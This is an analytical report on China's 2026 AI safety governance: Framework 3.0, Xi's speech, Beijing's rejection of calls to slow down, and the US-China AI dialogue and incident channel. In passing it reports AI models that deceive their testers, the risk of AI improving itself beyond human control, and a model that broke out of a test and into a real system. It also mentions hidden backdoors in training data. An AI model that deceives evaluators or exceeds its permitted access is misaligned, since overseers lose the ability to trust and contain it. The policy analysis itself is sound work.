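The framework carries no penalties, so companies could ignore it whenever safety costs them money. State television raised a milder version of this objection with Wen, asking how companies would turn the guidance into action when it isn't compulsory law. He replied that regulators can measure companies against the framework, and that companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprint of the interview.

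The first part of his answer is stronger than the second. Companies that need a regulator's approval will pay attention to the standards it uses to assess them. Customers have much less influence, because they can't see whether a developer has tested its model for deception or kept its agents apart.

The framework is also useful only if compliance with it can be tested. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said on state television that compliance testing still needs improvement. His centre helped to draft the framework, so he is well placed to judge. He wanted regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety barriers.

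The government has since planned stronger measures. China's new five-year plan for digital development calls for better assessment and registration of agents, Zhao Jingwu (2026) wrote in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a Legal Daily column. Officials could use TC260's list of risks in those assessments. But several of the American incidents happened during tests, before the developers released the models. A registration system that begins when a product goes on sale would come too late to prevent a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory.

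## Beijing's call for global governance and its refusal to slow down

Much of Framework 3.0's language on human control and international cooperation comes from a speech Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, eight weeks before TC260 published the document. Xi warned about AI and, in the same passage, objected to countries that use security as a reason to restrict it. Chinese officials repeated both ideas in September, when American executives called for slower development.

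### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference, an annual event where companies show their products and officials announce policy. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked countries to develop AI openly, keep it secure and controllable, protect cultural diversity, and agree on global rules, with an important role for the United Nations.

In his remarks on security, he said that AI must always stay under human control, then asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He didn't name any country, but a Xinhua commentary two days later complained in the same context about artificial technical barriers and the politicising of scientific cooperation, so he almost certainly meant American export controls.

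Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, that the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised loss of control with the Politburo, but as a risk of future technologies in general.

Arcesati warns against reading too much into Xi's phrase. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, used a broader sense that includes preserving human judgement and power. A chatbot that discusses a banned subject would be out of control in the political sense, even if it worked as its developer intended. Xi's phrase therefore overlaps with what Western safety researchers mean, but he may also have had other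 dangers in mind.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says safety used to come near the end of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI, if they mentioned it at all. She connects the change to the progress of Chinese models. Extreme risks seemed remote when those models were well behind. Now that they are close to the best models, Beijing has more reason to worry about such risks and more to gain from appearing responsible to foreign customers and governments. She does not say which motive matters more.

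### The cooperation provisions in Framework 3.0

Principle 1.4 of Framework 3.0 calls for international cooperation on AI safety. TC260 wants countries to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards and to reach a widely accepted global framework soon, which is almost exactly what Xi had said. In the preface, TC260 says it is looking for the right answers to four "questions of the times". Xi had asked four such questions in Shanghai, including how to get along with thinking machines and how to share AI as the gap between countries widens. TC260 itself tied the framework to his speech, whereas journalists drew many of the other connections between the September events.

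Section 4.5, on deepening consensus about AI safety, is only about a page long in the Chinese text. Li Yangchun, whose academy helped draft the framework, told state television that China also emphasises cooperation among many countries and helps build AI capacity in the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

The framework's diplomatic origins predate the speech. According to Xinhua's release notice, TC260 issued versions 1.0 and 2.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China announced in October 2023. The Chinese preface to version 3.0 does not mention the Initiative, but TC260 still opens its principles with the Initiative's formula of "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security and its demand that countries give weight to both development and security.

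In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China asks suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It opposes using a technical lead to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in another country's political system. Chen's complaint about "cognitive warfare" restates that objection in more alarming terms, so the idea that foreign AI could threaten a government was part of Chinese diplomacy almost three years before his article. China (2025) submitted the Initiative again to a UN panel on science and technology in Geneva in November 2025.

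Principle 1.4 names the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a platform for this cooperation. China launched WAICO in Shanghai on the day of Xi's speech. It has 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

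WAICO makes China's support for the UN less straightforward. China has one vote among 193 members in the General Assembly, but it proposed and hosts WAICO and could shape its agenda more easily. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She expects it to appeal to governments that can't afford the best American models and had no part in writing existing rules, but she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it is gaining ground.

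### AI as an international public good

Chen used an established official phrase in September when he called AI an "international public good". The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf published in English, had already called AI "an international public good that benefits humanity".

Economists define a public good as something that many people can use at once and that is hard to keep anyone from using, such as a lighthouse. AI fits this definition poorly. A developer can deny customers access to a closed model, and two laboratories can't run different jobs on the same chip at full speed. An open-weight model comes closer, since copying the file takes nothing from anyone else, but a university in Addis Ababa still needs computers and electricity to run it.

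Xi used the term more loosely, for things China supplies to other countries. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, and access for 30 countries to an AI system for weather warnings. He also announced AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These offers are useful but modest, since a hundred countries sharing the training places equally would get ten each a year.

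The phrase also supports the complaint about export controls. If AI belongs to humanity, a country that withholds chips or models is denying others something they have a claim to. China would otherwise have to argue on narrower grounds, such as trade rules, because the seller of an ordinary product may refuse a customer.

Chinese companies benefit too. Schaefer sees the popularity of free Chinese models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company in Malaysia that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. They say cooperation should avoid creating new technological dependence, and they acknowledge that China and the United States both try to draw other countries into their own systems of tests and rules.

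Beijing knew that some foreigners distrusted the offer. On 16 July, the day before the speech, a reporter from China's state television asked the Foreign Ministry about claims that China was courting the Global South to dominate AI and that its open-source models were a trap (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The question gave Lin a convenient chance to dispute those claims.

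Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks the Chinese message will carry more weight in countries without leading AI laboratories, which is most of the world, than in Washington. She also suggests that a language model Taiwan is building would be a hard test of China's promise to respect other cultures. The model draws on Taiwan's own government data, traditional Chinese characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, and she can't imagine Beijing supporting it.

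### The American calls to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he predicted a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Nobody can check that forecast until March 2027 at the earliest.

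Amodei wrote that slowing down worldwide would require cooperation with China. That is hard to combine with his request that Washington keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He said a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said they agreed with Amodei about slowing down, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

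Company leaders made these calls, and the US government did not adopt them. On Sunday, Trump played down the idea that his administration should step in, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported three days later that the administration had flatly rejected the industry's appeals because of the race with China. Rao's phrase "US calls to slow development" could mislead readers, because the US government had turned down the proposal before Beijing responded to it.

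Relations over AI were already bad that week. Three American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of illicit distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of trying to monopolize the industry. On Sunday the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

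### The Foreign Ministry's answer

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke about the calls at a regular press briefing on Monday 14 September. He said that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest.

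News agencies described the question differently. Castillo and Chan of the Associated Press say it concerned Amodei's essay. Xinhua's Chinese report says it concerned remarks by Altman and Musk, including their calls for a slowdown, and doesn't mention Amodei. Xinhua's English report names all three men. The reporter may have named all of them, and each agency may have picked the part its readers would find most interesting. As a result, American readers would see Guo's answer mainly as resistance to a demand for curbs on China, while Chinese readers would see it as a response to a proposal that everyone slow down.

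The Chinese wording is also less clear than "fear-mongering" suggests. Guo objected to 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading threat narratives of all kinds". That could include warnings that AI will escape human control, a reading suggested by the phrase "AI threat narratives" in Xinhua's Chinese headline. It could equally include Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead.

Guo may have been objecting to people using the dangers of AI as an argument against China, rather than to warnings about the technology itself. This reading fits the rest of his sentence better, since "confrontation" and "vicious competition" are things that countries and companies do to one another. It is also more charitable, because his own government issues such warnings. Less than five hours after Xinhua posted his answer, it posted the release notice for Framework 3.0, in which TC260 describes models that deceive their testers and asks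 whether AI could improve itself beyond human control.

Guo did not mention slowing down in either sentence. Curi and Caputo say the ministry was pushing back on the companies' calls, which is a fair reading because Guo asked for more development and criticised the tone of the debate. But he didn't rule out every future limit.

His answer was close to what the ministry had been saying all year. In April, Guo had told Washington to stop "technological coercion" after American officials accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories, according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). In June, his colleague Mao Ning said AI should not become an arena of confrontation and was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Guo didn't mention Chen's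 article or the framework in the reported answer, so the answer is not evidence that the three agencies coordinated their statements.

### Why Beijing would resist a slowdown

Guo gave no detailed reasons, but Chinese policy suggests several. Amodei's proposal came with continued limits on chips, which would make a joint slowdown unequal. If both countries agreed to train no model with more computing power than was used for the largest one in use today, American companies could spend the pause building data centres with the best chips, but Chinese companies could not. The American lead would probably be larger when the agreement ended.

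Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, whom Castillo and Chan quote, similarly asks what the cooperation the United States wants from China on advanced AI safety would look like while it restricts China's access to computing power. Amodei's supporters could answer that the two governments might share test results or warn each other about escaped agents, neither of which requires selling chips. These steps would be worthwhile, but much more limited than a joint slowdown.

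China's leaders also want the economic growth from AI. Xi said in Shanghai that the core industries of the "smart economy" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan, and he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. The government has built AI into its five-year plan and would need a strong reason to slow it down, particularly when Chinese companies are close behind their American rivals. Yao and colleagues cite a Stanford University index that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

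More generally, the Fudan researchers argue that because experts don't agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), governments can't tell when it has arrived or when to change the pace. If they tighten the rules too early, they lose benefits for nothing, but if they wait for certainty, the technology may become too deeply embedded to control. This is a good argument against a slowdown with no clear trigger, but it doesn't support going at full speed, because that risks acting too late.

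A trigger could also be something easier to observe than general intelligence. For example, two governments might agree that if a model breaks into an outside system, the laboratory must stop testing it until engineers have repaired the containment. Neither Xi's speech nor Guo's answer conflicts with such a rule, and Framework 3.0 provides some support for it by calling for emergency response.

### The charge of inconsistency

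Xi's request not to stretch the concept of national security in AI is hard to reconcile with Chen's six risks, so critics can accuse Beijing of doing what it condemns. If the United States exaggerates the danger of Chinese access to chips, China may be doing the same with foreign chatbots.

The best reply is that guarding against a threat differs from denying technology to others. If Beijing bans a foreign chatbot from government offices, the developer loses some customers but can still improve its product and sell it elsewhere. A Chinese laboratory may be unable to train a competitive model at all if Washington refuses an export licence for advanced chips. The 2023 Initiative makes roughly this distinction, since it lets each country apply its laws to imported AI and objects to interference in other countries' affairs.

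The reply works well for the measures that Chen proposed, because stricter reviews, a monitoring platform and more domestic chips would take nothing away from Americans except some sales. The measures are also consistent with Xi's second objection, to placing one country's security above that of others, since a firewall around a Chinese power station doesn't make Americans less safe.

It works less well as a general rule, because denying a group a tool can protect others from that group. If a group would use advanced chips to train a model that breaks into power stations, keeping the chips from the group protects the power stations, as a firewall does. Chen says that the danger comes from countries and organisations that possess these abilities. An American official could agree and conclude that fewer countries and organisations should have the chips.

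Beijing would then have to argue that American controls go much further than the threat requires. This is a serious argument, because advanced chips also help hospitals read scans and forecasters predict floods, so a broad ban hurts many people who have nothing to do with hacking. But showing how much restriction a particular danger justifies requires evidence about who buys the chips and what they do with them, and neither Xi's principle nor Chen's article provides any.

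The reply doesn't work for Chen's complaint about closed ecosystems. A company that withholds a powerful hacking model is guarding against the attacks he describes, so he can't consistently object to that precaution.

Beijing may soon also have to decide whether to withhold its own AI models. Arcesati mentions media reports that China could restrict access to some of its open-source models, though she says it is unclear whether the motive is safety or fear of losing know-how. Schaefer took Xi's speech as a sign that China isn't ready to give up on open source, but she also expects stricter rules on what Chinese developers can release. If China did withhold its strongest models from foreigners on security grounds, it could no longer say that it only protects itself and never denies others access to its technology.

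### The Paris Call and the UN Secretary-General's appeal

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing of models "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but neither China nor the United States did.

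China's absence from the Paris Call is weak evidence that it opposes the content, much of which resembles Framework 3.0. TC260 also wants testing and emergency response, and the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits that would have forced Chinese companies to slow down. But China is unlikely to commit itself in a small group led by France when it has just founded its own organisation and says the UN should have an important role.

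On 23 November, Guterres made a more demanding proposal, calling on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Some of the institutions and meetings needed for this already exist. Yao and colleagues describe a 40-member UN scientific panel and a first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July, with a fuller report and a meeting in New York expected in 2027.

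Beijing has good reason to support the first part of that proposal, because Xi had asked for a global framework "at an early date" and TC260 repeated the request in principle 1.4. Independent oversight would be much harder for China to accept. Inspectors checking whether a Hangzhou laboratory could contain its agents might need to see its models, training data and chip supply, and the government counts both AI and data among the domains of national security.

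## The US-China AI talks in New York and the Washington summit

While Chinese agencies published their warnings in September, Chinese trade negotiators were preparing to discuss AI with the United States. During Trump's visit to Beijing four months earlier, the two governments had agreed to hold such talks.

### From Beijing in May to New York in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years. He and Xi agreed there to start a government dialogue on AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) later that month credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

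This was a restart, because the two countries had already held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao recounts this history in an essay collection that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published in June 2026.

During his visit to Beijing in May, Trump invited Xi to the White House for their next summit on 24 September (Asia Times, 2026). On 21 July, Reuters reported that the two sides planned to hold the AI talks in September, before Xi's trip. The talks would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

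Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. That explanation does not account for the presidents' May agreement, which came two months before the Shanghai conference. A July article in Asia Times (2026) reported that the same commentators predicted Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Washington tightened those controls in November.

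On 16 September, four days before the talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that the United States remained the leader in AI but was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and a "bifurcation of our two systems" (Curi and Caputo). He didn't define either term. Shared risks are presumably those that could hurt both countries, such as an escaped AI agent or a criminal group that uses a model to attack banks. Bifurcation probably means that the two countries would end up with separate chips, software and standards. American export controls encourage such a split by giving Chinese companies a strong reason to build their own chips.

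Bessent also expected the talks to cover both open- and closed-weight models. An agreement on only one kind would mainly affect one country, since Chinese laboratories are the main supporters of open weights and the strongest American models are closed. For example, a rule about screening customers would affect Anthropic but have little effect on a model that anyone can download. A rule about publishing weights would mainly affect developers of open models.

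### Two accounts of 20 September

The delegations talked for about eight hours on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an AFP story, has the fullest account of what the Americans said afterwards. The Chinese delegation didn't speak to reporters.

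China's first account of the talks was a short text from the state news agency, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The text is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI only in its last sentence, "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues," though China Daily put AI in the headline. Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said a little more on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

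| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker** | Bessent, to reporters on the day | Xinhua, in a short text, then He Yadong on 24 September |
| **Status of the AI dialogue** | Something the two sides had discussed setting up | Already begun, with a "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism |
| **Matters discussed** | A way to communicate about AI, and an American proposal for notifying each other of incidents | No details |
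| **Next step** | Another meeting | "Close communication" on follow-up work |

These accounts are consistent. The Commerce Ministry apparently counted Sunday's conversation as a dialogue, while Bessent used the word for a regular series of meetings that did not exist yet. Mueller (2026) also reports in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* that the two sides discussed creating a formal dialogue. He Yadong's "first" is accurate because he applied it only to the trade mechanism, which was then in its eighth round. Someone who read only the Global Times headline could conclude that the 2024 Geneva talks never took place.

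The Chinese side may have said so little because it had not yet accepted the American proposal, or because it wanted to leave the announcement to Xi. Bessent had more reason to talk, since a promising result would help build expectations for the summit.

### The reported hotline and written framework

Some reports described the American proposal as a hotline, but AFP quoted Bessent as saying the United States had proposed "a notification mechanism between the two countries". He said it was for incidents, or for a situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI".

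The proposal for a notification mechanism is well sourced, but the name "hotline" came from the press and suggests two presidents on the telephone during a crisis. The mechanism could be much simpler, such as an agreed form that a duty officer in Washington sends to a duty officer in Beijing.

After the New York talks, there were also reports of a written framework for the dialogue. Neither AFP's account of Bessent's remarks nor the two Chinese accounts mention one. The governments included the dialogue in their lists of summit results a few days later, but those texts are too short to count as a framework.

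### Why trade officials ran the talks

A treasury secretary, a trade negotiator and a vice-premier responsible for the economy would not usually discuss escaped AI agents. The simplest explanation is that they already worked together. A senior American official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer were the "point guys on China", so it made sense for Bessent to handle AI too. He and his Chinese counterpart had been meeting in cities around the world, and a new forum would have needed its own staff, rules and trust.

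Bessent also has more experience with AI than his title suggests. He helped repair Anthropic's relations with the administration after its dispute with the Pentagon, and sources told Axios that operators of critical infrastructure trust him. Banks would be among the first victims of cheap, automated hacking.

The arrangement still affects what the talks can achieve. Trade officials are well suited to discussing the Chinese complaint about technological hegemony, because they can weigh chips against tariffs or rare earths in the same meeting. They are less suited to working out whether a model deceived its testers or exchanging evidence about a hacking group, which would require engineers and, in some cases, intelligence officers. Such people may have attended without being named, but neither government mentioned a security agency in its account.

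AI safety now also depends partly on the trade relationship. If the two sides cancel a round of talks over tariffs, they may also cancel the discussion of AI incidents, even though the risk of an incident hasn't changed. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, had warned of a similar problem before the Beijing summit. She wrote that if the two countries treat AI only as technological competition, they are likely to miss one of the few areas where they urgently need to cooperate and still can.

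It also means Chen's article is a poor guide to China's negotiating position. His ministry had no visible role in New York. The economic officials who did have one were trying to extend a trade truce and had little to gain from accusing two American companies of endangering Chinese power stations.

### What the Washington summit produced

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The White House released its list of results late on 25 September, and China released its own the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight items.

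The governments established a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and decided to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China had therefore accepted the main American proposal within a week.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official passages, which are almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026". The White House also wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout, where China wrote "AI".

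*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the new term. China's list doesn't mention this agreement, and Chinese officials have kept saying "AI". The difference could confuse readers, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human, while Trump uses it for all AI. The channel should therefore cover an ordinary coding agent that breaks into a company's servers.

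The leaders' remarks differed more than their texts did. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An AI incident that affected a military network might fall under the working groups or the memorandum, and the governments haven't explained which would apply.

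### What an incident channel could do

Xiao wrote in her essay that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments find it harder to distinguish a malfunction from an attack, and that this uncertainty can itself be destabilising in a crisis. If, for instance, an agent in a Californian laboratory's hacking test reached the open internet and entered the records system of a hospital in Chengdu, the hospital's engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. They would have no quick way to tell whether it was a faulty test or an intelligence operation.

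Qi Haotian of Peking University, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, had proposed a design for such a channel three months before Bessent announced the American proposal. Qi was writing about military AI and wanted the channel to have a deliberately narrow job. Officials would use it to establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, whether it was local or still spreading, and whether somebody had disguised it. They would not use it to decide who was to blame. Each side would send a minimum set of facts:

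- when the incident took place
- which sectors it affected
- how confident the sender was about the cause
- any signs of disguise
- what the sender had done to contain it

This is a sensible design, because an argument about blame could take weeks and the hospital needs to know within hours whether to disconnect its network. Dong Ting, also of the Tsinghua centre, makes a similar case from Cold War history. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans needed almost twelve hours to decode an important letter from Khrushchev. In several later crises, the hotline that the two governments set up in 1963 gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react, though it didn't settle any of their disagreements.

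The channel would have limits. A government can't report an incident until the laboratory notices it and tells officials, which can take months. Anthropic discovered in July that one of its models had broken into a real system in April. A government could also describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident. The other government could partly test that claim by watching whether the activity stopped, but it would have to trust much of the message.

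Such a channel is best suited to dealing with loss of control over AI, the danger that Wang Lihong and TC260 described. It helps much less with the danger in Chen's article, because no government will send a notice about its own hacking. It might help with criminals whom both governments want to stop. It doesn't address the complaint about export controls.

The governments have published few details about the channel. Berkowitz said in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for it or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent later said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, so China would have to report on Chinese laboratories too. But as of 17 November there was no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'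 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. He expected them to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

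The part about testing was new, and it could be the most useful part of the dialogue because many of the American incidents happened during tests. The two governments could explain how they check that a test environment has no internet connection without revealing how capable their best models are. Detailed test results would be much more sensitive, since a rival might learn from them which attacks a model can carry out.

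Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump was due to meet Xi that week at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the improved relationship. Beijing would also see them as new evidence for the charge of technological hegemony.

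When Xi and Trump met on 19 November, Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both positions allow for a bilateral channel, which requires no global rules, but Trump's leaves little room for the worldwide framework that Xi wants.

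The most substantial claim about the meeting came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

The scope of the agreement Bessent described is unclear. He spoke once of "any military decisions" and once of "major" military operations. If a general approves an attack and software then picks each target, a human has been involved in launching the operation but not in every decision. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement on military AI, so for now the claim depends on Bessent's word.

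In the same interview, Bessent said that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Bessent and Chen each described the other country's models as a source of hacking and concluded that his own country needed stronger technology. Unlike Chen, Bessent said that attackers were already using the other country's models, though he named no model or attack in the reported remarks.

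It is unclear whether the AI exchange that the two governments had promised for November took place. Neither Xinhua, in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, nor Bessent, in his reported remarks afterwards, mentioned a separate session. Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may regard that meeting as the promised exchange. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole and expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

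### Whether China timed its statements for the talks

No official on either side publicly connected Chen's article or Framework 3.0 with the talks. Neither document appears in Xinhua's or the Commerce Ministry's accounts of the New York talks, in China's list of summit results, or in Bessent's reported remarks. Somebody may have raised them privately during the eight hours of discussion, but there is no evidence of it.

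In their article on the coming talks, Curi and Caputo included the Foreign Ministry's warning against "fear-mongering" as part of what they called the big picture. AFP presented the New York meeting in the context of rising fears that AI could wipe out humanity. It was reasonable for the journalists to include this context, but it is not evidence that Beijing planned the statements as a sequence.

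There is a fair case that the talks and the summit influenced the timing of these publications. Chinese officials had known the date of the summit since May and about the AI talks since at least July. Chen's article isn't part of an annual series, so he could have published it in August or October. By publishing it a week before the talks, he put China's grievances on record and reminded other Chinese officials that his ministry had an interest in a subject that trade negotiators were about to discuss. TC260 then published its framework with an English version, which helped to show that China had its own safety rules.

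The calendar is a simpler explanation for most of this. The framework is released annually, and version 1.0 came out at almost the same point in September. Chen's article appeared in the cyberspace regulator's magazine the day before National Cybersecurity Week opened, an obvious time for that magazine to print an article about a security barrier. Trump proposed 24 September for the summit, so Beijing did not choose that date to fit its own campaign.

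The content of Chen's article also suggests that it wasn't meant as a message to Washington. His proposals were for Chinese officials, and China Daily's English report left out the two models' names, which an editor who wanted to pressure American negotiators would very likely have included.

Xi's July request for stronger safeguards also prompted the statements, as did American companies' disclosures over the summer that their models had broken into real systems. Several Chinese agencies would probably have spoken about AI risks in September even if Trump and Xi had had no plans to meet.

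Framework 3.0 would therefore almost certainly have come out that week anyway. It is less clear why Chen's article appeared then. Cybersecurity Week is the more likely reason, though he or the magazine's editors may also have had the talks in mind. The Foreign Ministry answered when it did because a reporter asked on Monday about remarks that American executives had made over the weekend.
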